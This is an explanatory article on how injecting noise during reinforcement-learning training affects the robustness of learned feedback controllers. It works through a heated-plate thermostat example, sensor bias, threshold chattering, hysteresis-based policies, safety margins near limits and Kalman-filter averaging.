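# Training noise and the robustness of learned feedback controllers

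## What is a learned feedback policy, and what can go wrong with its inputs?

A feedback controller measures some quantity, compares it with a goal and acts to close the gap. A thermostat does this for room temperature, and cruise control does it for a car's speed. Engineers have traditionally designed such controllers from equations that describe the machine. Researchers can also train them by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, scores the results and gradually changes its rule for choosing actions. Controllers trained this way have steered fusion plasmas and walking robots. They can also fail badly when the sensors are noisier than they were in training, or when the machine runs under different conditions. One easy remedy is to deliberately add random noise during training. Whether this works depends a good deal on the fault, and several different faults are called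 "noise".

### The feedback loop

Engineers call the system under control the plant, even when it is a robot. A sensor measures the plant, an actuator such as a motor or a heater acts on it, and the controller turns the sensor's signal into a command for the actuator. Boyd, in *Feedback control systems*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, explains the arrangement with a plate on an electric heater. The plate settles at the temperature

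T = T_amb + α(P + D)

where T_amb is the temperature of the room (about 70°F), P is the heater's power in watts, D is any other heat flowing in or out, and α is a thermal resistance of about 1°F per watt. Suppose the plate should sit at 150°F and must never pass a safety limit of 160°F.

Without a sensor, the obvious rule is to supply a constant 80 W, which works until something changes. In a room 5°F colder, the plate ends up 5°F too cold, and if α drops to 0.9, it ends up 8°F too cold. Boyd then adds a thermometer and a correction, P = 80 − 10(T − 150), which removes ten watts for every degree above the target. This shrinks errors by a factor of 1 + 10α, or about eleven, so in the colder room the plate is now less than half a degree too cold. But with feedback, the thermometer's errors also affect the plate's temperature.

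### How reinforcement learning finds a policy

In reinforcement learning, the rule that maps readings to actions is called a policy. Boyd chose the numbers 80 and 10 by hand, but in a learned policy an algorithm finds the numbers. These are usually the weights of a neural network, and there may be many thousands of them.

Training needs a reward, a number that scores each step. For the plate it might be minus the distance from 150°F, with a large extra penalty for any step above 160°F. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

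V = E[r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …]

where γ, a number a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to do this, the actor-critic method. The actor is the policy. The critic, a second learned function, estimates the total reward that will follow a given action in a given state. During training the policy picks its actions partly at random, so at 148°F it may supply 95 W one time and 110 W another. If the critic's estimate for an action is better than the average for that state, the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the action more likely. If the estimate is worse, it makes the action less likely. In the paper's demonstration, a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah needed about 200,000 training steps before it ran well.

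The algorithm never needs the equations of the plant, but the policy it learns is fitted to the plant and sensors used in training. If the simulated thermometer was perfect, the reward did not penalize a policy that works only with perfect thermometers.

### Five faults that look alike

Boyd's equation gives only the temperature at which the plate settles. Two more lines describe the loop from step to step:

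x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

y(t) = x(t) + v(t) + b

Here x is the true temperature, u is the power the policy commands, and y is the reading it receives. The function f describes how the plant behaves. A simple version for the plate is f = x + 0.1[u + w − (x − 70)/α], so each watt of surplus heat warms the plate by a tenth of a degree per step. Boyd's policy becomes u = 80 − 10(y − 150). The other letters stand for things that go wrong.

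Measurement noise, v, is random error in a reading, and it averages to zero over time. If a typical error is 1°F, the heater's power fluctuates by about 14 W and the true temperature by about 1°F, but both have the right average. Averaging a hundred independent readings reduces the typical error to 0.1°F.

Measurement bias, b, is a lasting offset that averaging does not reduce. If the thermometer reads 12°F low, the loop settles with the reading at 149°F, which looks fine, but the plate is at 161°F, which is over the limit. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* includes a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300° and did so by holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

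Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, produced the same effect with a learned policy. Their plant was a simulated tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field, and one of the policy's tasks was to hold the plasma's stored energy at 270 megajoules. Partway through a run, they added a constant 50 megajoules to the energy reading. The policy cut the heating until the reading returned to about 273, which put the true energy near 223. With an offset of −50, the true energy ended near 318. These results support their claim that the policy responds to measurements rather than just replaying memorized settings, but they are not evidence that it resists bias. A policy that tracks its reading more closely passes more of the offset into the plant.

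In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) compared the effects of random and constant disturbances on the cart-pole, a standard task in which a moving cart keeps a hinged pole upright. They trained policies with four algorithms, without disturbances, and then added either fresh random noise at every step or a constant offset from the third step on. The offsets generally reduced performance far more than the noise did, and even small offsets could reduce it sharply, although one policy's performance stayed close to ideal under a constant extra force of up to 5 newtons on the cart.

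Process noise, w, acts on the plant itself. Draughts and stray heat change the plate's temperature, the thermometer correctly shows the change, and feedback reduces it. A stray 5 W of heat would warm the plate by 5°F without feedback, but warms it by 0.45°F with Boyd's correction.

Actuator error is the difference between the commanded heat and the heat the heater delivers. A heater that always falls 5 W short has the same effect as a 5 W heat loss. A heater that delivers 90 percent of every command also makes every correction 10 percent too weak.

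That is already close to the last fault, a change in f. A plate half as thick warms twice as fast, so the 0.1 in f becomes 0.2. The thermometer is perfect and 80 W still balances the plate at 150°F. But an error now flips sign and grows by a fifth at each step, instead of shrinking to a tenth of its size as it did on the old plate, and the swings widen until the heater reaches the end of its range. Random heat could never do this to the old plate, because it disturbs the loop from outside without changing how the loop responds to an error.

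Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, warn that ordinary manufacturing tolerances might make a controller trained on one robot unstable on another of the same type. In a milder case, Vernade and colleagues halved the damping in all six joints of the Half-Cheetah, as lubrication might, and the trained policy's performance dropped drastically.

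### Operating points

An operating point is the steady condition around which a plant runs, such as a flow speed, a load or a target value. Pointing a fan at the plate changes its load and lowers α from 1 to 0.5. Under Boyd's policy, the plate then settles at 143°F with the heater at 147 W, instead of at 150°F and 80 W. The plant's response to an action changes too, since an extra watt now raises the settled temperature by half a degree instead of a whole one. A policy trained only at the old load has no data on the new readings or the new response.

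Sometimes a new target alone changes how a system responds to the controller. The simple plate responds equally to each watt at 120°F and 150°F, but a real plate also radiates heat, increasingly fast as it gets hotter, so it responds less to each watt at a higher target. Tokamaks behave similarly on a larger scale. Choi and colleagues point out that even within one machine, the same beam power can affect stored energy differently depending on the plasma's density, impurities and the condition of the wall.

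### Partial observation and memory

So far the thermometer has measured everything that matters about the plant, but most sensors measure only part of it. Venkataraman and Seiler write the reading as y = Cx + v, where x is now a list of quantities and the matrix C picks out what the sensors measure. Vernade and colleagues give the example of a robot whose sensors measure how fast its joints turn but not their angles. The controller cannot get the angles from one reading, but it can work them out by adding up the speeds over time.

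A policy that uses only the current reading is memoryless. It must respond the same way at 155°F whether the temperature is rising or falling, which is a problem near a safety limit. Noise makes this worse, because a single reading of 158°F may come from a hot plate or a bad measurement, and the policy can't distinguish them without neighboring readings. Control engineers usually compute an explicit estimate of the hidden state from all past readings. In reinforcement learning, it is more common to give the policy its last few readings or a moving average, or to use a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step.

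Even with memory, a policy cannot always distinguish a biased sensor from a change in its surroundings. Suppose the thermometer that reads 12°F low is replaced by an accurate one, and the room is 12°F colder. Under Boyd's policy, both cases settle at a reading of 149°F and a power of 91 W, and the whole history of readings and commands can be identical. But the plate is at a safe 149°F in the cold room and at 161°F with the biased thermometer. Even a policy with unlimited memory would need a second sensor or some prior knowledge of the room to tell the two cases apart.

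### Where noise can enter during training

Injected noise is randomness that the designer deliberately adds during training. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of more than sixty simulated test tasks, sorts disturbances by where they enter, and injected noise can be sorted the same way. The designer can disturb the readings on their way to the policy, the actions on their way to the plant, or the plant itself. For the plate, that means random errors in the thermometer's readings, random errors in the heater's output, or random gusts and a randomly chosen thickness. Training across randomly varied plant parameters, often together with sensor noise, is called domain randomization.

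How often a disturbance changes matters as much as where it enters. Gu and colleagues let a disturbance change at every step or only once per episode (one complete trial). A thermometer error redrawn at each step is measurement noise, but an error drawn once and held for the whole episode is a bias, which trains the policy for a different problem, so it helps to check which one a paper means. Choi and colleagues trained their policy "under uncertainty", meaning that the plasma's properties and the delivered actuator values drifted slowly and randomly. They added no noise to the measurements of the plasma outputs.

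Injected noise is easy to confuse with exploration noise, which most algorithms use anyway. A heater policy that always supplies 80 W at 150°F will never produce evidence that 70 W would have been better. OpenAI's *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, a guide to one widely used algorithm, therefore recommends adding random changes to the actions in training and none at test time. That algorithm records each action with its noise included, and the critic estimates the value of following the noise-free policy from then on. Exploration noise widens the range of experience but, in principle, doesn't change which policy is best.

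With injected actuator noise, the policy might command 80 W and the simulated heater deliver 74 W or 87 W, but the record contains only the 80 W command. The command earns the average reward over all those outcomes, so this is a different problem from the noiseless one and may have a different best policy. Actuator noise is less distinct from the policy's own randomness in algorithms that include that randomness when scoring a policy, such as proximal policy optimization, which Choi and colleagues used. The two still served different purposes in their work, and for testing they switched off the policy's random choices but left on the drifts in the plasma and the actuators.

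### The claim

The idea that noise can make a controller depend on the right features is older than deep reinforcement learning. In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) evolved robot controllers in simulation and set two conditions for them to work on real robots. A controller should depend only on features of the simulation that have a counterpart in reality, and it should tolerate inaccuracies in how the simulation models them.

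The modern case for training noise also has two parts. First, noise is supposed to change what a policy relies on. It is meant to discourage threshold reliance, where success depends on an action changing at one exact value of a reading, and to favor persistent features, such as a steady rise, which last over many samples and survive a small error in each. Second, this change is supposed to make the policy more robust in general, including to biased sensors, new operating points and altered plants. The heated plate example gives a reason to test these claims separately. A policy that acts on the average of many readings relies on no single value, but it will still run the plate too hot whenever the thermometer reads low.

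## When does reliance on a threshold make a controller brittle?

A household thermostat relies entirely on thresholds, and it isn't brittle. Suppose a similar controller supplied the heated plate with 160 W whenever the thermometer read below 150°F and no power otherwise. In the simple plate model, the temperature soon swings between about 146°F and 154°F. A thermometer error of 1°F never changes the controller's output, because the plate is about four degrees from the threshold at every reading. The threshold is also the target temperature, so heating below it and cooling above it both move the plate toward the target.

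### Switching is often the best policy

The fastest way for a car to start from rest and stop at a mark 100 m away is to accelerate fully up to some point and then brake fully. Control engineers call this bang-bang control because the action is always at one end of its range or the other.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain when it is optimal. They take a plant whose state s changes at the rate

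ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a

where the action a can be anything from −1 to 1. If the reward depends only on the state, the best action at each moment is the one that maximizes

p · g(s) · a

where p measures how much a small change in the state would add to future reward. This expression is a straight line in a, so its highest point is at one end of the range. The best action is 1 when p · g(s) is positive and −1 when it is negative, and it switches abruptly when the sign changes. (If p · g(s) stays at exactly zero for a while, the rule doesn't settle the action.) The answer changes if effort has a price. With a cost of |a|, doing nothing becomes a third option, and with a cost of a² the best action generally takes values in between.

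Reinforcement learning often finds policies that switch between extreme actions. Seyde and colleagues trained policies on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of test tasks, and in six of their eight tasks the reward did not penalize effort. The policies could choose any action in the range but tended to settle on the extremes, especially on a finger-spinning task, a two-legged walker and a four-legged runner. On a cart-pole task where the reward did penalize effort, the policy used extreme forces to swing the pole up and then almost no force to balance it. When the researchers allowed only the extreme actions, four learning algorithms generally did about as well as they had with the full range.

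These policies were not especially fragile either. Seyde and colleagues tested them with noisy, delayed, stuck and missing sensor readings, and the policies restricted to extreme actions were about as robust as the unrestricted ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the unrestricted policies were mostly switching between extremes too. In a more informative experiment, they added penalties for large or abrupt actions to the reward. This made the motion smoother but the policies only slightly more robust, and the four-legged robot scored worse on the original task. The researchers suggest that a robot's body smooths out jerky commands because it cannot follow every switch. On real hardware, switching also wears out the machinery, and simulated scores don't include this wear.

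### Three ways a threshold can fail

So a threshold makes a controller brittle only when there is some further defect. One such defect is chattering, in which noise moves the reading back and forth across the threshold and the action switches rapidly with it. Sometimes chattering only causes a delay. A spacecraft can turn to a desired orientation in either of two directions, and a controller that uses a threshold to choose may keep switching between them. In a simulation from *A Novel Four-DOF Lagrangian Approach to Attitude Tracking for Rigid Spacecraft* (2022), a hand-designed controller of this kind chattered for the first 9 seconds and reached its target late. *Hybrid Kinematic Control for Rigid Body Pose Stabilization using Dual Quaternions* (2017) reports up to 20 seconds of chattering in a similar problem, with another hand-designed controller that also recovered.

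A threshold can also be right next to a serious failure. Suppose the reward favors a hot plate but heavily penalizes anything above 160°F. One step at 160 W takes the plate from 152°F to just under 160°F, so a policy with a perfect thermometer earns more reward by heating at any reading up to about 152°F. If the plate is at 153°F and the thermometer reads one degree low, the policy heats it to almost 161°F. A single wrong reading causes this failure, without any chattering. The remedy is to keep some distance from the failure. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a simulated vehicle had to avoid pedestrians, and its ordinary learned policy was not robust to errors in its inputs. A setting that made the vehicle keep a greater distance reduced collisions.

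The last defect is a threshold fixed in absolute units, such as meters or degrees, when the right value depends on conditions. It can cause errors even with perfect sensor readings. If the car brakes as hard as it accelerates, it should start to brake at 50 m. On a wet road that halves its braking, it should start at 33 m. If it still waits until 50 m, it stops 50 m past the mark. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a toy example with an agent on a treadmill. At most treadmill speeds, a small change in speed does not change the best policy. But if the agent is barely faster than the treadmill, a slight increase in the treadmill's speed abruptly changes what the agent should do.

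### The circle and the obstacle

Besides wasting time, chattering can make a learned policy fail. *Hysteresis-Based RL* (de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) gives two examples.

In the first, a point moves around a circle of radius 1 and should reach the rightmost position, (1, 0), and stay there. Its coordinates obey

dx/dt = −u·y, dy/dt = u·x

so the action u, between −1 and 1, is simply the speed of rotation, with positive values counterclockwise. The reward is −|θ|/π, where θ is the angle from the target. It is 0 at the target and −1 at the opposite point, (−1, 0), and it is the same for the upper and lower halves of the circle. A policy trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO) learned roughly the obvious rule, which is to turn clockwise from the upper half and counterclockwise from the lower half.

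De Priester and colleagues then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured position. The point moved clockwise to the target from (−0.81, 0.59) and counterclockwise from (−0.95, −0.31). When it started at (−1, 0), it was still near there after 4 seconds, although it could travel half the circle in 3.1 seconds at full speed.

The second example is a vehicle that moves forward at a constant speed and can steer sideways:

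dx/dt = 1, dy/dt = u

Here u can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The target is at (3, 0), and an obstacle is in the way. The reward is again symmetric, so passing on the left is worth as much as on the right. The policy was trained with a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action and picks the action with the highest value. It learned to pass on the left when y is positive and on the right when y is negative. With noise of magnitude 0.1 on the measured y, the vehicle got past the obstacle when it started at y = 0.15 or y = −0.15, but hit it when it started at y = 0.

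These tasks differ from the thermostat in where the correct action moves the system. A correct choice moves the plate toward its threshold, but it moves the point on the circle or the vehicle away from the boundary between left and right. A wrong choice moves the point or vehicle back, so if correct and wrong choices alternate, it stays near the boundary. On the circle, this takes more time and reduces reward. The vehicle keeps moving forward while its steering alternates, so even a short delay can cause a crash.

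### Why better training cannot remove the boundary

A memoryless policy for these tasks must have such a boundary. If a policy always turned clockwise, the point would pass the target and keep circling. To hold the point at the target, the policy must push it back from both sides, so some starting points lead there clockwise and others counterclockwise. The two groups must meet somewhere on the far side of the circle. An obstacle divides the vehicle's starting points in the same way.

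A policy whose action varies continuously with the reading can also get stuck without noise, because its action must pass through zero between full speed clockwise and full speed counterclockwise. At the reading where the action is zero, the point stays where it is. De Priester, Bell and colleagues (2024) saw this in *MultiHyRL* with a PPO policy that steered a vehicle among eight or ten obstacles. From a few starting points, the vehicle got stuck in front of an obstacle although its sensors were perfect.

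A policy that jumps straight from one action to the other avoids the standstill but is still vulnerable to noise. *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* (Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues, 2006) proves this for a broad class of systems. For any error size ε, however small, and any starting point within ε of the boundary, some sequence of measurement errors no larger than ε keeps the system within ε of the boundary. In the obstacle case, this holds for as long as the vehicle stays in the region in front of the obstacle, which is long enough for a crash. An error of that size can put the measured state on either side of the boundary, so at every moment some error makes the policy steer back toward it.

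A more accurate sensor shrinks the dangerous region but never removes it. Longer training or a larger network doesn't remove it either, as long as the policy uses only the current reading.

### Random noise and worst-case noise

The theorem shows that such errors exist, but an ordinary sensor may never produce them. To hold the system in place, the errors must keep matching its position. Independent random errors sometimes put the reading on the correct side of the threshold several times in a row, which lets the system escape.

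A rough calculation for the circle shows how quickly this happens. It assumes that the controller takes a reading every 0.05 seconds and always turns at full speed, so the point moves 0.05 radians per step. The error in the angle is uniformly random between −0.1 and 0.1 radians and drawn afresh for each reading. From the boundary, the first step takes the point 0.05 radians to one side. The next reading has a 75 percent chance of being on the correct side, which moves the point to 0.1 radians, where no error is large enough to turn it back. Otherwise, the point returns to the boundary. Reaching 0.1 radians from the boundary takes 2.7 steps on average, or 0.13 seconds.

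That makes the 4-second standstill on the circle a little puzzling. De Priester and colleagues report the magnitude of the noise but not how it varied over time. The noise may have been correlated from one moment to the next, or the PPO policy may have turned only slowly near the boundary, as continuous policies do. In either case, the result is not good evidence that ordinary random noise would hold a sharply switching policy in place for that long.

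In later experiments by de Priester, Bell and colleagues, the error had a fixed size and changed sign at every sample. On the circle, such an error would make the point step 0.05 to one side, then 0.05 back, indefinitely. In their obstacle courses, for many starting points, position errors of magnitude 0.2 left the vehicle stuck in front of obstacles. This noise averages to zero, like ordinary measurement noise, and a policy that averaged each pair of readings would cancel it exactly. But an adversary who knew about the averaging could choose different errors. A constant error only moves the boundary and does not cause the system to get stuck there.

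### Hysteresis

The remedy is hysteresis, which makes the controller's action depend partly on its previous action. A thermostat might turn the heat on below 148°F, turn it off above 152°F, and leave it unchanged in between. Small errors within that gap then no longer switch the heat on or off. A gap of this kind also stopped the chattering in both spacecraft simulations.

Hysteresis-Based RL, or HyRL, adds such a gap to a learned policy. After ordinary training, de Priester and colleagues locate the critical points, where small differences in position send the system in opposite directions, and divide the space there into two regions. They then extend each region across the boundary by running the system backward in time from points close to it. On the circle, they ran it backward for half a second, which extended the clockwise region to cover 0° to about 203° and the counterclockwise region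 to cover about 157° to 360°. They train a separate policy for each region, starting from the original policy. A stored variable, q, records which policy is in use and changes only when the reading leaves that policy's region.

At the leftmost point, 180°, both policies are allowed. If q selects clockwise, the point moves clockwise, and an error of 0.1 radians (about 6°) cannot bring the reading to 203° and trigger a switch. The researchers expect the second round of training to be no more demanding than the first. Neither new policy has to learn an abrupt jump, which is difficult for a neural network because its output normally varies continuously.

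de Priester and colleagues compared the old and new controllers with identical noise from five starting points in each example, and with both initial values of q. The PPO policy got stuck at the leftmost point of the circle, and the DQN policy hit the obstacle. HyRL reached the target in every case. From starting points near the boundary, the direction it took depended on the initial value of q, as it should.

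The guarantee is weaker than these results suggest. De Priester and colleagues require the overlap between the regions to be wider than the magnitude of the noise. But if errors can reach 0.1 in either direction, two successive readings from the same position can differ by 0.2, so the overlap must exceed 0.2 to protect against every such sequence. The circle's overlap, about 0.8 radians, is ample. For the obstacle, De Priester and colleagues show only that the overlap is at least 0.11. If it is that narrow, errors that alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 could still make a vehicle on the center line switch back and forth.

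The 2024 experiments were a harder test, because the policy had to find obstacles in an overhead image and the noise affected position, orientation or both. The version with hysteresis reached the target from every starting point under every noise setting. Without noise, its paths were typically slightly longer than the ordinary policy's.

Neither of these papers compares hysteresis with the simpler option of adding sensor noise during training. The ordinary policies in both were trained on accurate readings. de Priester, Bell and colleagues argue that training against an adversary cannot solve the problem for a memoryless policy, but they did not test this. The 2006 theorem supports them for worst-case noise, since it applies to memoryless policies however they were trained. The theorem doesn't rule out that training noise would help against ordinary random errors, or that a policy with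 memory would learn something like hysteresis by itself.

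## Why might noise in training discourage reliance on exact thresholds?

A policy trained on perfect readings can switch its action at exactly 152.00°F and get the full benefit. If the readings contain random errors during training, the same switch sometimes triggers the wrong action, and the reward falls. Noise could discourage reliance on exact values in four ways: it blurs the policy's average response, lowers the reward for running close to a limit, penalizes steep responses, and favors policies that average their readings. Each of these effects has limits, and the best policy under noise often still contains a threshold.

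### Blurring the jump

Take a policy that commands −1 for readings below zero and 1 for readings above zero. The true value is x, and the sensor adds Gaussian noise (the familiar bell curve) with standard deviation s. Each single action is still −1 or 1, but the average action at a given x is

2Φ(x/s) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. This average rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is steepest at x = 0. More generally, the noise turns a jump of size D into an average response whose slope is at most

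D/(s√(2π))

For D = 2 and s = 0.1, that is about 8. A change of 0.01 in the true value then changes the average action by at most 0.08. Without noise, the same change can change the action by 2.

Engineers use this effect deliberately by adding a fast signal, called dither, to the input of a switch. Iannelli, Johansson and colleagues (2006) prove in *Averaging of Nonsmooth Systems using Dither* that if the dither is fast enough, the plant behaves almost as if the averaged response had replaced the switch. They also show that the slope of the averaged response is at most the peak of the dither's density times the total size of the jumps. They state this bound for bounded, periodic signals, but using a Gaussian density in it gives the formula above. *CROP* (2021) has a similar bound, looser by a factor of two, for a learned estimate of an action's value.

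The plant does the averaging here, so the noise must change quickly compared with the plant. The noise must also take a spread of values, so a square wave, which alternates between two fixed values, does not meet the theorem's conditions. An error that alternates between −0.2 and 0.2 turns the switch into two smaller jumps with a flat stretch between them, where the average action is zero. This fits the obstacle experiments of de Priester, Bell and colleagues, in which vehicles got stuck under errors that alternated in this way.

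The main limit is that the noise blurs only the average action. The policy still contains the jump, which returns when the noise is removed. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes keeping the noise on after training. Suppose a policy reaches some target reward in 90 percent of runs when Gaussian noise with standard deviation s is added to its readings. If an adversary then adds errors whose combined size over the run (the square root of the sum of their squares) is at most s, the paper's bound guarantees that the policy still reaches the target in at least 61 percent of runs. The guarantee does not cover the same policy with the noise off.

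Blurring does affect which differences between policies training can reward. With perfect readings, the jump is clearly different from a smooth policy that has the same S shape as the average response but a slope of about 27 at the center. With noise of s = 0.1, the average response has a maximum slope of 8.0 for the jump and 7.6 for the smooth policy. If the plant responds mainly to the average action, the two earn nearly the same reward, so training barely favors one over the other.

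Adding noise to the actions has a similar effect. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) analyzes learning from an expert whose actions have noise added to them. The noise spreads each of the expert's choices over neighboring actions, and this smoothing weakens as the noise decreases.

Switching off action noise after training can also reduce reward, because the best policy with noise need not be the best one without it. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) constructs a problem in which this loss grows at least in proportion to the noise's standard deviation. This is a worst case, so the loss may be smaller in ordinary tasks. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) trained policies for a simulated swimming robot with a cost limit, using noise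 variances from 0.01 to 1, and then switched the noise off. The noise level affected the results, and too much noise could impair learning in one of the two algorithms.

### Keeping a distance from the limit

Suppose more is better up to a limit L, and crossing L costs C. The controller aims for x, but a random error moves the result, so the expected reward is

x − C·P(x + noise exceeds L)

Without noise, the best aim is L itself. With Gaussian noise, aiming slightly higher gains a little reward but makes a crossing more likely. If d = L − x is the distance from the limit, the two effects balance when

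(C/s)·φ(d/s) = 1

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. Solving for d gives

d = s√(2 ln(C/(s√(2π))))

For C = 10, the best distance is about 0.27 at s = 0.1 and 0.035 at s = 0.01. The formula holds only if C is larger than s√(2π) and the controller cannot go so far past the limit that the extra reward outweighs the penalty.

A controller for the heated plate might earn one point for each degree but lose 100 points for exceeding 160°F. If its typical error is 1°F, the best aim is about 157.3°F.

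Manufacturers face the same trade-off when they fill cans. Jordan (2006), in *The Optimum Upper Screening Limit and Optimum Mean Fill Level*, studies the "canning problem", in which manufacturers have to scrap or rework underfilled cans and give away product in overfilled ones. The best average fill is therefore somewhat above the minimum.

Unlike the blurred response, this distance is part of the policy and remains when the noise stops. A policy trained at s = 0.1 therefore stays 0.27 from the limit even when there is no noise to guard against. Training with too little noise is worse. A policy trained at s = 0.01 keeps a distance of only 0.035, and if the real noise is 0.1, it crosses the limit about 36 percent of the time, compared with 0.3 percent for a policy trained at s = 0.1. The 0.27 distance also protects against small biases, but a constant error of 0.3 exceeds it. The policy learns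 to keep its distance only if the training reward penalizes crossing the limit.

Whether random actions during training teach a controller to keep away from a threshold depends on the learning algorithm. In a textbook task called cliff walking, a simulated walker loses one point per step and 100 points for stepping off a cliff. It takes a random action 10 percent of the time. One of its four moves leads over the edge, so each step beside the cliff carries a 2.5 percent risk of a random fall, an expected loss of 2.5 points. Walking one row farther away adds only two steps to the whole trip. An algorithm called SARSA includes the random actions when it scores the policy, so it learns a safer path. Q-learning estimates the value of acting without them and learns the path along the edge, from which the walker sometimes falls during training. If the random actions are gradually phased out, SARSA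 also learns the path along the edge.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) cites the cliff as an early observation that action noise in training can make behavior more robust. The paper studies a related method, entropy regularization, which encourages randomness by adding a bonus to the reward. The bonus is α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. With four safe actions, the entropy can reach ln 4, about 1.39. Beside the cliff only three actions are safe, so a safe policy's entropy can reach at most ln 3, about 1.10. To get a large bonus, a policy therefore has to avoid places with few safe actions and places that soon lead to them.

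As α increased, the most likely path moved farther from the cliff and took longer to reach the goal. The researchers then ran policies using only the most likely action in each state. These policies generally withstood action noise better if they preserved more safe options, and could remain safe under stronger noise than in training. This supports the idea that a policy can keep its distance from the cliff after the training randomness is removed. But the evidence for robustness is experimental and covers only noise in the actions, so it doesn't show that the same policies tolerate bad readings.

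### A penalty on steep responses

Noise can also make a steep response expensive far from any limit. Let R(u) be the expected total reward from taking action u now and following the policy afterwards. The policy π receives the reading x + v, where v is small, averages to zero and has variance s². Expanding the reward to second order in v and averaging gives

E[R] ≈ R(π) + (s²/2)·[R″·(π′)² + R′·π″]

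Here R′ and R″ are the first and second derivatives of the reward with respect to the action, and π′ and π″ are the slope and curvature of the policy with respect to the reading. If π already gives the best action, and that action is not at the end of its range, then R′ is zero and R″ is normally negative. What remains is a loss of

(s²/2)·|R″|·(π′)²

so doubling the slope quadruples the loss. If the reward falls with the square of the error in heater power, Boyd's response of 10 W per degree loses 100 points per step when the typical reading error is 1°F. A response of 5 W per degree loses 25, although it also corrects real temperature errors more weakly.

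The classic version of this result comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns to match known targets. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, adds small random errors to the network's inputs. This adds two terms to the average training error, one proportional to the square of the network's slope and the other to its curvature times the difference between its output and the target. At the best fit, the output nearly equals the average target, so the curvature term vanishes to first order in the noise variance. Training with small noise is then equivalent to training without noise and penalizing steepness. The result assumes a large data set and a network flexible enough to fit the average target.

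*Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation* (2019) uses the same expansion for any smooth loss, and *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) points out that for linear regression the slope penalty is exact even for large noise. The mathematics is solid, but a control reward need not have the curvature that the penalty depends on. Seyde and colleagues explained bang-bang control with a reward that is linear in the action. R″ is then zero, so the slope penalty disappears, while R′ is not zero because the best action is at the end of its range. This argument against steep responses therefore fails under the same conditions that make switching optimal.

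In some problems, noise even favors decisive outputs. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* also considers logistic regression, which predicts the probability p that an example belongs to a class. The noise penalty is proportional to p(1 − p) times the squared size of the weights. Since p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at p = 0.9, the penalty encourages confident predictions as well as small weights.

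The effect of noise also depends on where it enters. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the change in action caused by sensor noise is at most the policy's steepness times the rate at which the noise changes. This is a reason to prefer a flatter policy when the readings are noisy. Noise in the actions can have the opposite effect. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), reinforcement learning tends to fit policies to the rapid random changes used for exploration, which can make their commands jittery. The paper proposes penalizing steepness directly.

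Some algorithms add noise to the actions used to train the critic. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) applies Bishop's argument to this practice and finds that the noise penalizes steepness in the critic's estimates, not in the policy. In the paper's experiments, the noise alone did not stabilize learning.

None of these expansions applies at a jump, where the slope is infinite. Suppose the correct action is −1 below zero and 1 above it, and the reward falls with the square of the action error, so a wrong action reduces the reward by 4. If the true values are spread evenly around zero, integrating the expected loss of a sharp switch over them gives 8s/√(2π), or 0.32 for s = 0.1. This loss is finite and proportional to s, not s². If a steep ramp of width 0.01 replaces the jump, the true loss is about the same, but the small-noise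 formula gives 4, and its result grows without limit as the ramp narrows. The formula is reliable only when the noise is small compared with the range of readings over which the action changes.

### Averaging over time

A policy with memory has another option, which is to rely less on each reading. Suppose a hidden quantity x changes by a random amount with variance 1 at each step, and a sensor measures it with error variance V. The best running estimate is the Kalman filter, which corrects the previous estimate by a fraction L of its difference from the new reading:

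new estimate = old estimate + L·(reading − old estimate)

For this simple case, the general formulas that Venkataraman and Seiler give reduce to

P = (1 + √(1 + 4V))/2, L = P/(P + V)

where P is the variance of the error just before the new reading arrives. When V = 1, L is 0.62, so the latest reading supplies most of the estimate. When V = 100, L is only 0.095, and the last seven readings together supply about half. The typical error of a single reading is then 10, but that of the estimate is about 3.

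Noise favors persistent features in a fairly literal sense here, because a single high reading hardly moves the estimate, but a lasting change eventually moves it by the full amount. Using the estimate should also reduce chattering, since with V = 100, successive readings typically differ by about 14, but the estimate moves by only about 1 per step.

The disadvantage is delay. After a sudden real change, the filter with L = 0.095 needs about seven steps to move halfway to the new value. If a designer trains for V = 100 but the real sensor has V = 1, the slow filter's typical error is about 2.1, compared with 1 for the raw reading. The policy would then do better to use the raw reading alone.

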